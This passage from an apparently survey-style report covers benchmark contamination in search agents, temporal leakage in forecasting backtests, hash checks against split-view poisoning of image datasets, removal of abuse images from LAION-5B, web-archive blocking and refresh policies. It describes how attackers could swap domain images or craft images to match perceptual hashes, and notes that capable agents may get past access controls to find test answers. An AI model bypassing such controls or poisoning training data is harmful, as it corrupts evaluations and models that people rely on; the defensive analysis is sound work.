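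The researchers first tested the models without search tools. Given four attempts per question, the models correctly answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of BrowseComp questions at least once. This doesn't prove that the models had seen the test, because the facts behind the questions also appear on ordinary web pages, and four attempts make lucky guesses more likely.

Second, they let the agents search a collection from which they had removed every document that supported an answer. The collection came from BrowseComp-Plus, Chen, Ma and colleagues' (2025) version of BrowseComp, in which agents search stored documents instead of the live web. The average success rate fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. The researchers conclude that agents use search to confirm their guesses and do badly when they find no confirmation. But the remaining documents included many near misses meant to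 distract agents. It may also be sensible for an agent to drop a guess that no document supports.

The third test gives more direct evidence. In more than half of the agents' queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned a supporting document, agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The researchers then wrote 335 new questions, also called LiveBrowseComp. Each depends on at least one little-known fact from the previous 90 days, such as a minor software vulnerability. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop is unlikely to be because the new questions are harder to answer by searching, since people solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

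The order of the models also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 rising from last place on BrowseComp to sixth and GLM 5.1 falling from fourth to seventh. But the two rankings still had a correlation of 0.74, so BrowseComp remains a rough guide to how well models find new information. Background knowledge is useful to users, and is a problem mainly when an evaluator wants to know how well an agent can research something unfamiliar.

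### Forecasts of events that have already happened

Leaks are harder to avoid in forecasting tests. Waiting for real events takes months, so researchers often run a backtest, in which a model forecasts an event whose outcome is already known. The model is only allowed to see pages from before a cutoff date, which researchers usually enforce with a search engine's date filter. But a page can keep its old publication date after its owner adds new information.

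*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested search engines' date filters on 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The study collected about 100 pages per question, with the cutoff set to the day the question opened. About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. At least one page directly revealed the outcome for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

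Web pages with early dates can contain later information for several reasons. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, had received updates through 2023. A 2016 article had a list of related stories that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. One page gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Missing information can also reveal an answer. For example, a timeline of US-Iran relations that ran to 2025 and listed no war answered a question about whether the two countries would go to war by 2024.

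Pages had more time to change when the cutoff was older. Information from after the cutoff appeared in about 46% of Google's pages for questions from 2021 and 2022, but in 27% for questions from 2025.

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability of event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

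$$B = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.24 with clean pages and about 0.11 with pages that revealed the outcome or strongly hinted at it. This difference is not the average effect on a backtest, because the researchers used only 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the outcome, and they gave the model the leaky pages without the dozens of clean ones that an ordinary search would also return. The same model also judged which pages leaked, although its ratings matched human annotators' ratings fairly well.

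Even after pages with later facts are removed, the search engine's ranking still reflects what people later found important. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff before December 2018 and found prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. Removing updated pages can also bias the test by making a forecaster look better than it was, if the original versions would have misled it.

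Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, compared a date filter alone with a date filter plus a language model that removed results containing information from after the cutoff date. Four models answered 300 questions under both conditions and scored 12.7 to 16.4 points higher with the date filter alone. That increase is larger than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test, so a difference in filtering could affect scores more than a difference in models.

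Ma and colleagues point out that not all of this gap comes from leaks. The second filter, which kept only 40% to 43% of the results, also removed legitimate material, such as published schedules of future events. In a separate check of 10,000 filtered results, 137 (1.37%) still contained facts from after the cutoff. At that rate, if leaks are independent, a model that reads eight results has about a 10% chance of reading at least one leak, although a later fact doesn't necessarily reveal the outcome.

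The model may also know the outcome from training, which no search filter can prevent. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that even a partial memory helps a lot. Suppose an honest forecast has a squared error of $b_0$, and leaked knowledge moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the true outcome. The new error is

$$(1 - w)^2 \, b_0$$

Moving halfway therefore removes three quarters of the error.

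The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison between earlier and later events for five leading models, using only events after the models' cutoffs, which the models could not have memorised. Four of the five still did better on the earlier events, probably because their knowledge was more current for those. Zhang and Stadie prove that an evaluator cannot separate this legitimate advantage from leakage using scores alone. The evaluator needs outside information, such as results from a similar model that had not seen the outcomes, or a known cutoff date at which to look for a sudden jump in errors.

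### Blocklists, secrecy, new questions and fixed corpora

A blocklist stops an agent from opening sites known to have the test. It takes little work to maintain, and an evaluator can add new addresses and rerun the affected questions, as Anthropic did. But it only covers copies that somebody has already found, and blocking whole sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face also removes legitimate sources. Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters with a search of the agent's logs for the exact wording of test questions. That search would still miss paraphrases and translations.

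Other defences are meant to keep models from seeing the test. A canary string is distinctive text that a benchmark's makers add so that developers can find the test and exclude it from training data. It works only if every copy includes it, and Han and colleagues found that people had removed it from some copies of HLE and GPQA. Restricting access can fail too, because one approved user can upload an open copy. Han and colleagues also warn that capable agents may get past simple access controls or encryption.

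A private test is safer because there is no public file for an agent to find, but outsiders can't check its questions and answers. It also becomes less private with use, because an agent may send parts of a question to a search company and a model provider may keep the whole question in its logs.

New questions reduce both kinds of contamination for a while. But the LiveBrowseComp questions are already public, so people can copy them, and later models can learn the facts behind them. Writing replacements by hand is slow, so *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search the web for recent facts and write 800 questions in English and Chinese. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 46.2% of them with search and 9.0% without. People checked 400 of the questions, and 87.8% passed every test of accuracy and clarity. An agent can lose points on the others because the questions themselves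 are flawed.

New questions also expire like other live-web tasks, and evaluators have to retest older models on each new set because its difficulty may differ.

BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed corpus, so the agent searches only a stored collection of 100,195 documents. Chen and colleagues built the collection by giving OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question with its answer and asking it to find supporting pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence. The team also added distracting pages, which it found by searching Google for parts of each question.

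Everyone who uses the corpus searches the same documents, and nobody can add a leaked answer later. Evaluators can also separate the effect of the model from that of the search engine. For example, GPT-5 solved 55.9% of the questions with a simple keyword search and 70.1% with a search engine that compares meanings.

The fixed corpus also has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues kept only 830 of the 1,266 questions. They dropped 124 because o3 found no usable evidence, 137 because their program couldn't download a page and 175 because the question failed human checks. The remaining questions may favour models that search like o3. The corpus is also tiny compared with the web, and it doesn't stop a model from answering from memory.

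Newer tests use larger collections. BrowseComp-Wikipedia, which *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* introduced, has 232 questions answerable from English Wikipedia. In *CORE* (2026), agents search for those answers in about 6.1 million articles from a November 2023 snapshot. The snapshot predates BrowseComp, so it can't contain copies of the test. *CORE* also uses BrowseComp-Plus questions with a corpus of 553 million web documents that other researchers had built independently of the test. Searching this corpus is closer to searching the web, but its size makes it harder to check for copies of the questions.

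Fixed corpora can solve the problem of later edits in forecasting tests if the pages were saved before the outcome was known, but they don't necessarily solve the ranking problem. El Lahib and colleagues describe a FutureSearch system that returns only stored pages but orders them using live Google results. The questions also become unusable for newer models that learned the outcomes in training, so the maintainers have to keep saving pages about events that haven't happened yet.

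## Hashes, stored copies and web archives

A fixed corpus gives every user the same documents, but someone must store them and have the right to share them. The maintainer of a URL-list dataset can get part of the benefit by publishing a hash, or short fingerprint, of each file instead of the file itself.

### Checking a download against a hash

When the maintainer first downloads an image $x_i$, a program computes its cryptographic hash $h_i = H(x_i)$, and the maintainer publishes the hash beside the address and the caption. A user who later gets a file $x_i'$ from that address keeps it only if

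$$H(x_i') = h_i$$

If an attacker has bought the domain and put up a different picture, its hash won't match the one recorded in the dataset, and the user's program discards the file. Carlini and colleagues, who proposed this defence against split-view poisoning, recommend a hash function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. An attacker can still keep an image out of the dataset by changing it, but can't replace it with another.

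Hashes take up little storage space. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes for all 5.85 billion entries of LAION-5B would take up about 187 gigabytes, while the images take up several hundred terabytes.

A hash match proves only that the file is the one the maintainer hashed. It doesn't show whether the original content was acceptable. The illegal images that Thiel found through LAION-5B in 2023 would have passed a hash check if the files were unaltered. If a site has closed, users can't recover its photographs from their hashes. Users also have to trust the maintainer to publish an honest list of hashes.

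A hash also can't reveal changes made before it was computed. LAION computed its hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023, well after it had collected most of the addresses, and it had not kept the images from its first download. If an image changed in between, its hash matches the replacement, but its caption and safety score still describe the original. An attacker who bought a domain in 2022 and replaced its images could therefore have valid hashes for the replacements. The 2022 search for attacks on LAION-400M found none, so such attacks probably affect few images.

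LAION's account of these hashes mentions MD5, an older function for which people can build two different files with the same hash. An attacker could have prepared such a pair, shown LAION the harmless file and swapped in the other one later. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION also publishes SHA-256 hashes, which don't have this weakness.

### What a strict check costs

Carlini and colleagues had the original image files of Conceptual Captions from 2018, and compared them with what the same addresses returned in 2023.

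| Images | Number | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| On the 2018 list | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Online, with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% |
| Online, but changed | 1.8 million | 55% |

A strict check would therefore keep a third of the dataset. The user loses 0.4 million images to dead links and would lose another 1.8 million to the check.

Almost all of those 1.8 million changes were probably harmless. In 2022, only about 1% of the dataset's images, or 34,000, were on expired domains. Even if someone had bought all those domains and replaced every image, that would explain only about 2% of the changes. Owners presumably re-encoded, resized or cropped most of the other changed images.

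A user who downloads a newer list, within its first year, should lose far fewer images. About 38% of the surviving images were unchanged after five years. If files changed at a constant rate, about 18% of the remaining unchanged files would change each year. Actual losses may come in jumps, because a site that switches to a new image format can change its whole collection in a day.

Whether a third is enough depends on the size of the list. A third of LAION-2B-en, for example, would still be about 770 million images. But the surviving third would not be a random sample, because it would favour sites whose owners never change their old files.

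A trainer can accept exact matches and investigate mismatches instead of discarding them all, for example by checking whether the domain has a new owner. This would keep many re-encoded images, though ownership records are often hidden or out of date.

### Perceptual hashes keep more and protect less

Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes. The common method pHash shrinks an image to a small grey version and describes it as a mixture of light and dark waves. It keeps only the broadest waves and turns each one into a bit. Two images count as the same if their hashes $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ differ in at most $\tau$ bits:

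$$d\bigl(p(x), p(x')\bigr) \le \tau$$

Here $d$ is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the hashes differ. Compression mainly alters fine detail, so a recompressed photograph usually passes.

pHash works poorly on cropped or mirrored images because these edits move the broad pattern of light and dark. In *MONET*, which presents a large image dataset, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) found that the hashes of two versions of one picture can differ as much as those of two unrelated pictures after such edits, so no threshold reliably separates the two cases. A perceptual check on Conceptual Captions would therefore keep many of the 1.8 million changed images, but not all. Carlini and colleagues expect it to keep more data than a strict check, but they don't say how much.

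More seriously, an attacker can fool a perceptual hash. It ignores most of the information in an image, so many different pictures share the same hash. An attacker can adjust the pixels of a poisoned picture until its hash matches the published value, testing it privately as often as necessary before putting it online. COYO-700M comes with only perceptual hashes, which should catch a squatter's advertisement but offer little protection against an attacker who designs images to match them.

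Aubin and colleagues used SSCD, a neural network trained to recognise copies, to find duplicates that pHash missed. SSCD recognises flipped and cropped copies much better than pHash does. It converts each image into a vector, and they treated pairs with a similarity above 0.75 as near-duplicates. A user could compare the vectors of a new download and the original in the same way, but a skilled attacker could probably fool a neural network too.

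Removing duplicates is a partial defence against poisoning. The filters used for *MONET* removed about 27 million duplicates. To get past them, the attacker in the earlier CLIP experiment would probably need a thousand pictures different enough not to be removed as duplicates but similar enough to teach the model the same mistake.

### Publishing a hash does not mean anyone checks it

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to include SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. An earlier release of LAION-5B had included hashes, but they covered only the text of each image's address and caption, so they would have matched even if the image had changed.

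The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub had image hashes but no official program for downloading the images. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub program does so by default, while the PubFig program requires the user to run a separate script.

Large lists are easier to protect because most people download them with the same program, img2dataset. Carlini and colleagues added an option to it that verifies SHA-256 hashes, so users can now block the attack. There seems to be no published count of how many turn the option on. Many probably don't, since they could lose more than half of the images they would otherwise get, and nobody has yet seen the attack outside research.

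LAION writes that its hashes ensure no unknown images can enter a training set built from the list, but this is true only for users who compare the hashes.

### Publishing the images

A maintainer who distributes the image files avoids this trade-off. The files don't change when a website does, so users can verify every hash without losing any images. Two recent datasets do this, but on very different legal grounds.

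*Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) contains only images marked as public domain or released under CC0, a licence that waives all rights. About 60% of the 38 million candidate images came from museums, libraries and similar institutions, and the rest came from Wikimedia Commons and the nature-observation site iNaturalist. *MONET* is more than eight times as large as Public Domain 12M and mostly reuses earlier web datasets.

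| | Public Domain 12M | MONET |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 12.4 million | 103.8 million |
| Main sources | Museums and libraries, Wikimedia Commons, iNaturalist | LAION-2B-en, COYO-700M, Flickr collections, Conceptual 12M, AI-generated images |
| Rights in the images | Public domain or CC0, as marked by the source | Mixed, and often unclear |
| Licence of the dataset | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
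| After a complaint | The maintainers hide the image, then restore or replace it | The paper's main text gives no procedure |

The Apache licence on MONET can easily mislead users about the rights to its images. About 71 million of the images, or 68%, come from LAION, COYO and Conceptual 12M, which are lists of links to other people's pictures. LAION can license its list, but not photographs it doesn't own. Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't own the web images either. They excluded known stock-photo sites and pictures with likely watermarks, but say that this is "not a representation of legal clearance".

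Even a clear licence can leave users unsure how to comply. About 11 million of MONET's images come from a collection of Flickr photographs under a licence that requires users to credit the photographer. Meyer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how an image generator's output could meet this requirement, so they accepted only images that don't require credit.

European law allows commercial text and data mining of copyrighted works unless the owner has opted out. Meyer and colleagues compared the addresses in their dataset with a registry of about two billion opted-out addresses, run by their own company, Spawning, and found no matches. When Hugging Face made the same comparison for Conceptual Captions, 25.4% of the addresses were in the registry. These results are valid only for the date of the check, since owners can opt out later.

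In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed a photographer's suit over LAION's download of one of his pictures. LAION had downloaded it while building its lists, to check whether the image matched its description. A higher court in Hamburg rejected his appeal in December 2025. Both decisions concern copying an image to analyse it, and don't give a maintainer permission to publish the image for others to download.

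Public-domain images avoid most copyright problems but are less representative. Meyer and colleagues warn that the collection has too much old and Western material. Public-domain images can also raise privacy problems, because a photograph may still show an identifiable person.

The replacement rule in *Public Domain 12M* is meant to deal with flagged images without shrinking the dataset. Anyone can flag an image, which immediately hides it from users until a reviewer decides. If the reviewer agrees with the flag, the maintainers replace the image with a similar one from about 25 million spares, choosing by content, size and visual quality. This keeps the dataset's overall make-up nearly constant, but two teams that download it a year apart may get different files. A malicious user could also temporarily hide many harmless images by flagging them.

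These datasets are large enough to be useful. Aubin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter image generator on MONET alone. It scored 0.74 on GenEval, a test of how well pictures match their descriptions, compared with 0.55 for the older generator SDXL and 0.87 for the much larger Qwen-Image. A model trained on MONET also did better than one trained on the same number of random images from the unfiltered sources. Losing part of a web dataset may therefore do little harm if the rest is well chosen, although a hash check keeps unchanged files regardless of their quality.

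### Removing illegal images from a published list

In 2023, Thiel counted 1,008 live links to known or likely child abuse images in LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the dataset because of Thiel's report, and in August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries.

Two child-protection organisations, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, gave LAION about 16 million hashes of known abuse images, and Thiel supplied further ones. LAION compared them with the image hashes it had computed in 2023 as a defence against poisoning. It could therefore find suspect entries without opening any of the links or seeing any of the images. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had found. (The matches from the three sources add up to 2,861, so some links were probably on more than one list.)

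LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit, because many of the links were probably already dead. But that limit applies only to material the organisations knew about. A cryptographic hash can't identify a new image, or a known one that somebody has resized. LAION also removed millions of other entries that an automatic classifier had rated as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. A stricter version also leaves out most pornography.

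A new release doesn't change the old copies, which LAION can only ask users to delete. Someone who still has the old list $L_{\text{old}}$ can compare it with the new one, $L_{\text{new}}$, and find everything that LAION removed:

$$R = L_{\text{old}} \setminus L_{\text{new}}$$

The user can then delete the images in $R$ without downloading the other 5.5 billion again. A list of only the 2,236 suspect links would be a directory of abuse images, so LAION removed about 65 million entries from the less strict version. As a result, only about one in 29,000 entries in $R$ is a suspect link.

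This works only if the user has kept each image's address or another identifier. It also does not change models already trained on the old data.

MONET shows how a versioned list can help people who build new datasets from old ones. Aubin and colleagues kept an image from LAION-2B-en only if it was also in the stricter version of Re-LAION, which removed 1.29 million images. But they took another 18.5 million images from COYO, which also draws on Common Crawl, and they mention no comparable revision of it. An image that LAION had removed could therefore have come back through COYO if MONET's automatic safety filters missed it.

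LAION also removed 399 links to photographs that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly revealing private information about children, though it could confirm the problem for only some of them. Removing a link does not take the photograph off the web, so the child's family would still have to ask the website to take it down.

### What web archives can recover

If the maintainer has no stored copies, a web archive may have some. The Internet Archive checked all 5.4 million addresses from Pew's link-rot study, including the samples of news sites, government sites and Wikipedia references. It found that 26% of the addresses were dead: 16% had copies in its Wayback Machine, and about 10% did not. Another 18% still worked but had no saved copy, so their content could disappear completely.

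The 16 points probably overstate what the archive could recover for an arbitrary list. Pew took its general sample from Common Crawl, and the Internet Archive has added recent Common Crawl data to the Wayback Machine, so the Wayback Machine covers almost all the dead pages from the last three years of the sample. An image list would benefit much less, because Common Crawl mainly collects page text and code, not images.

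The Internet Archive also reports having copies of 96% of the external links from New York Times articles published in 2013. It collected those links from articles already in the Wayback Machine, which it acknowledges makes good coverage more likely.

A saved copy of a web page may not be usable. The Internet Archive lists login pages, paywalls, bot blocking and script-heavy pages among the obstacles to saving the web. It did not check for error pages sent with a success code, so some of the recovered pages may contain nothing useful. Even a perfect copy of a shop's page can't process an order, because the archive doesn't have the shop's software and database.

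The archived copy may also be from the wrong date. A dataset needs $x_i(t_i)$, but the archive may have saved the page two years earlier or after a new owner took over the domain. If the archived file matches the published hash $h_i$, it is the right file, whatever its date or source. The same check would make it much safer to recover missing images from sources that users have no reason to trust, such as a stranger's hard drive.

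Archives are better suited to repairing individual references than to restoring huge datasets. Volunteers and automated programs have used the Wayback Machine to fix more than 30 million broken links on hundreds of wikis. But the Internet Archive limits bulk downloads, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. At one file per second, for example, requesting the 89 million DataComp images that Oh and colleagues could not download would take almost three years.

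### Publishers are closing the archives

Some websites no longer let archives save their pages because their owners worry that AI companies will take the content from the archives. Fortune (2026) reported in April that 241 sites, including those of The New York Times and USA Today, were refusing the Internet Archive's crawler. Reddit barred the Wayback Machine in 2025 for similar reasons.

USA Today Co. owned 87% of the sites that Nieman Lab, a journalism research group at Harvard, found blocking the Internet Archive in its first analysis, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The company had added the restrictions in 2025. Some of its newspapers went further, including the Des Moines Register. Anyone who looks up one of that paper's addresses in the Wayback Machine gets a message that the address is excluded, and the exclusion presumably hides older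 copies too.

Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that Nieman Lab had found more than 340 local news sites limiting the Internet Archive's access by May 2026. The two counts may cover different groups of outlets, so they don't give a reliable growth rate. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that the list also includes European media.

Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, calls the archive "collateral damage" in the dispute over AI training. He argues that publishers are wrong to block it, because AI companies could only take articles through its public interfaces, which it already restricts. Publishers may still prefer not to rely on the archive's controls. Articles that disappear after 2025 from sites that block the archive will be harder to recover than older ones.

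Some refusals are also hard for crawlers to recognise. According to Common Crawl's summary, *Web Crawl Refusals*, a study by Ansar, Sperotto and Holz, found that blocking is inconsistent and poorly signalled. If a server refuses a crawler without an error code, the crawl may contain a refusal message instead of the article, and a hash would verify that message just as it would the article.

### Deleting pages from Common Crawl

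Blocking a crawler affects only future crawls. If a publisher blocks Common Crawl's crawler, its earlier articles stay in the archive, where anyone can still download them, according to Search Engine Journal. Publishers have therefore begun to demand deletion.

In June 2026, the American trade body Digital Content Next told Common Crawl to stop collecting its members' protected content and to remove what it already had (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Common Crawl had previously agreed to remove articles from The New York Times and from publishers represented by the Danish Rights Alliance, but The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that content from both was still available.

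Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, denied misleading publishers. He said that the organisation starts removing material promptly, and that nobody there had claimed the work was instant or complete. The archive's design makes this explanation at least partly plausible. Common Crawl packs many pages into each immutable archive file. Deleting one article means replacing the whole file, which changes its hash and can break any index that points to positions inside it. This slows removal, but publishers can't work out from it when the removal will be finished.

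Users of the archive need to know about these removals too. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) decided to publish every legal opt-out request it had received. It has since marked that announcement as obsolete, and its website now has an "Opt-Out Ledger". Tobitt reports that one entry from a trade association covers more than 900 news websites. A record of requests is useful, but it doesn't show which pages Common Crawl has actually removed or from which files. A researcher who trained on a 2022 crawl would need to know both.

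### What a dataset record should contain

A maintainer can prevent many of these problems by recording the following fields from the start. They would be enough to check most files, replace missing ones and apply later removals.

| Field | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Capture time | When the maintainer downloaded each item | Shows which version the caption and scores describe |
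| Hash | The SHA-256 hash of the original file, computed at the time of capture | Detects changes and verifies copies from other places |
| Source | The original address, any redirects, and the licence and opt-out status on that date | Lets users trace the item and check the rights |
| Version | A number for each release and a hash of the complete list | Shows exactly which dataset a team used |
| Removal log | The item number, date and general reason for each removal or replacement | Lets users update old copies |

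A stored file may need a second hash if the host has changed it. Meyer and colleagues found that nearly 2% of the Wikimedia photographs in their collection carried an instruction to rotate the picture, and they corrected the copies they host. The corrected files no longer match the originals, so a user who had only the original hashes would reject them. With a hash for each version and a note about the rotation, the user could verify both versions.

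The removal log has to be less detailed for dangerous or private material, because listing the address of every abuse image or leaked photograph would help people find them. Listing item numbers is safer if the old list is no longer easy to get. LAION's method of hiding the few suspect links among millions of others works even if the old list is still easy to get.

All of these records depend on the maintainer being honest and their account not being hacked. An attacker who could change the list could also change the hashes, and could send the altered version only to selected users. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing the addresses, captions and hashes in a public log, modelled on the logs of websites' security certificates. Each user could then check that they had received the same list as everyone else, and outsiders could see when an entry changed.

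## Snapshots or fresh content in safety-relevant uses

A complete dataset record helps someone who needs to know exactly what a page contained on a certain day. But a patient who asks about a drug dose needs current advice, and even a verified copy may contain advice that has since been withdrawn. Whether stored or fresh content is safer depends largely on whom an error harms and how soon anyone would notice it.

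### Five uses compared

| Use | Whom an error harms | When someone would notice | Safer default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing what a model was trained on | People whose images or data went into the model, and its later users | Possibly never, because the live page looks normal | Snapshot |
| Comparing the safety of successive models | Users of a model that seems safer than it is | Weeks or months after release | Snapshot |
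| Testing agents against hostile pages | Users of the agent, and outsiders if the test reaches real sites | At the first real attack | Stored attacks, with regular additions |
| Answering medical or emergency questions | The patient or the person in danger | Within minutes in a fire, perhaps never for a wrong dose | Fresh content from checked sources |
| Tracking new threats | The organisations that attackers target next | When the next attack succeeds | Live pages, with dated copies |

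To check what a model learned from, an auditor needs the files that the developer downloaded, or at least their hashes if the files are illegal to keep. If the auditor downloads from the dataset's URLs today, an attacker may have put the original images back, and a model trained on poisoned images would pass. A domain squatter may also have replaced a photograph with a casino page long after training, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the model was trained on that page.

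Broken pages usually make a later model look worse on a capability benchmark, but they can make it look better on a safety test, which is more dangerous. Suppose a model obeys hidden instructions on 36 of 300 hostile pages in March, a rate of 12%. By September, 100 of the pages have disappeared, and its successor obeys the instructions on 24 of the remaining 200. The two models are equally vulnerable, but if the evaluator counts the missing pages as attacks that the successor resisted, the rate appears to fall to 8%.

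Storing attacks makes tests with hostile pages repeatable, but saving the page may not be enough. With cloaking, the server sends different content to different visitors, so the evaluator also has to reproduce the server's rules. Developers may also train their agents on a published set of attacks, in which case a good score is weak evidence that the agents will resist new ones.

Medical and emergency questions both need current answers, but they leave different amounts of time for checking. Clinical guidelines usually change over years, so a hospital can take a few days to review a revision. The safe route out of a wildfire can change within the hour, so a system that gives evacuation routes can't wait for someone to review every update. It would be safer for the system to accept updates only from a few official sources chosen in advance.

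Threat analysts need fresh pages most of all, because older copies can't cover new attacks. Some fresh reports will be wrong or planted, but analysts have the expertise to check them before acting. Dated snapshots help them work out when a campaign began and preserve pages that attackers later delete.

### How often to refresh

One refresh schedule can't suit every subject, because facts change faster in some subjects than in others. As a simple illustration, if a subject's facts change at a constant rate $\mu$, a copy of age $a$ is wrong with probability $1 - e^{-\mu a}$.

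Suppose a maintainer copies the pages once every interval $T$, reviews each new copy for a full interval, and then uses it until the next one is ready. The copy in use is always between $T$ and $2T$ old, so the average share of outdated answers is

$$S(T) = 1 - \frac{e^{-\mu T} - e^{-2\mu T}}{\mu T}$$

The review also has a benefit. If reviewers find hostile changes at rate $\nu$, a share $e^{-\nu T}$ of those changes gets through. Let $q$ be the share of new copies with a hostile change, and let one hostile answer be as harmful as $k$ outdated ones. The harm per answer, measured in outdated answers, is then

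$$H(T) = S(T) + k\,q\,e^{-\nu T}$$

For the example, assume that 1% of new copies have a hostile change, that a hostile answer is 20 times as harmful as an outdated one, and that reviewers find half of the hostile changes within a day.

*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) estimates how fast web pages change from repeated downloads over a week. The half-life, or the time it takes for half of the pages to change, was about 16 days for slow-changing subjects, such as company facts and policies, and three hours for fast-changing ones, such as live scores and prices. Only 34.3% of the changes examined would have made a stored answer wrong. Multiplying the rates of change by that share gives the rate at which stored answers become wrong, about 1.5% a day for slow-changing subjects and 8% an hour for fast-changing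 ones.

The table shows the harm per 100 answers.

| Refresh interval | Harm from hostile changes | Slow subject: outdated answers | Slow subject: total harm | Fast subject: outdated answers | Fast subject: total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live page, no review | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 1 hour | 19.4 | 0.1 | 19.5 | 11.3 | 30.7 |
| 1 day | 10.0 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 93.5 | 103.5 |
| 3 days | 2.5 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 99.9 | 102.4 |
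| 7 days | 0.2 | 14.5 | 14.7 | 100.0 | 100.2 |

For the slow subject, the best interval is just under three days. For the fast one, it is better not to review at all, because the answer goes out of date much faster than reviewers can check it.

A short review helps only if $k\,q\,\nu > 1.5\,\mu$, that is, if it removes harm from attacks faster than it adds harm from outdated content. On the fast subject, reviewers would have to find half of the hostile changes in less than about 70 minutes. If they can't, the maintainer has to limit the damage in other ways, such as using fewer sources.

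The assumed rates are rough. Multiplying by 34.3% treats every change alike, although that figure is an average over all subjects after one day, based on a small language model's judgments. Pages also don't change at a constant rate. When Mansoor and colleagues estimated the rates from the first hour alone and tested them after 24 hours, 3.3% of the reused content was stale, compared with 1.4% when they estimated and tested the rates on the same data. Even their "timeless" pages about history and definitions had a half-life of only 22 days, although the facts on them hardly ever change.

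### Refresh rules in practice

Mansoor and colleagues built their estimates into FreshCache, a system that stores answers from web searches and reuses them when someone asks a similar question. It reuses an answer only if the estimated chance that a source page has changed is at most 10%. Under their formula, an answer can be up to about 39 hours old if its subject changes slowly, or about 18 minutes old if it changes quickly. If the answer is too old, the system fetches the pages again, though it may still reuse the list of addresses. It never stores answers about traffic or weather.

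The 3.3% stale rate comes from a simulation with 31,201 queries, in which FreshCache avoided 98% of searches after 24 hours. An older method with a fixed expiry time for each type of subject avoided 72% of searches, and 14.9% of what it reused was stale. A version of FreshCache with a trained risk model lowered the stale rate to 0.1% but reused far fewer answers on two outside sets of questions. None of these were tests on medical or emergency questions, where a 10% limit might be too generous.

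Servers could in principle make refreshing efficient by reporting whether a page has changed since a program's last visit. In a live check, only 11.3% of servers replied that their page was unchanged, so a system usually has to download the whole page to find out.

More frequent refreshing doesn't always improve search results. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) proposes weekly checks on a scientific search index, based on how fast new papers arrive and how far the index lags behind the live collection. But for all 100 training queries that had relevant papers with known dates, those papers were from before March 2025. Updating the index between March and May would mostly have added papers that compete with the relevant ones.

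Fresh documents give limited help in medicine. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested five models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed. Adding the summary of the top PubMed result to each question raised their F1 scores, which combine missed and wrong answers on a scale from 0 to 100, by 3.2 to 16.2 points. The best model still scored only 42.2.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about revised clinical guidelines. Without search, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Adding search tools changed models' accuracy by −3.15% to +14.14%. Models also did gradually worse on newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at their training cutoff, so developers can't assume that a model needs to search only for guidelines published after its cutoff.

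A model can also misapply the right document. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each. The best model recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but included everything that mattered in only 77.9%. Models typically left out a condition that patients must meet or got the strength of the recommendation wrong.

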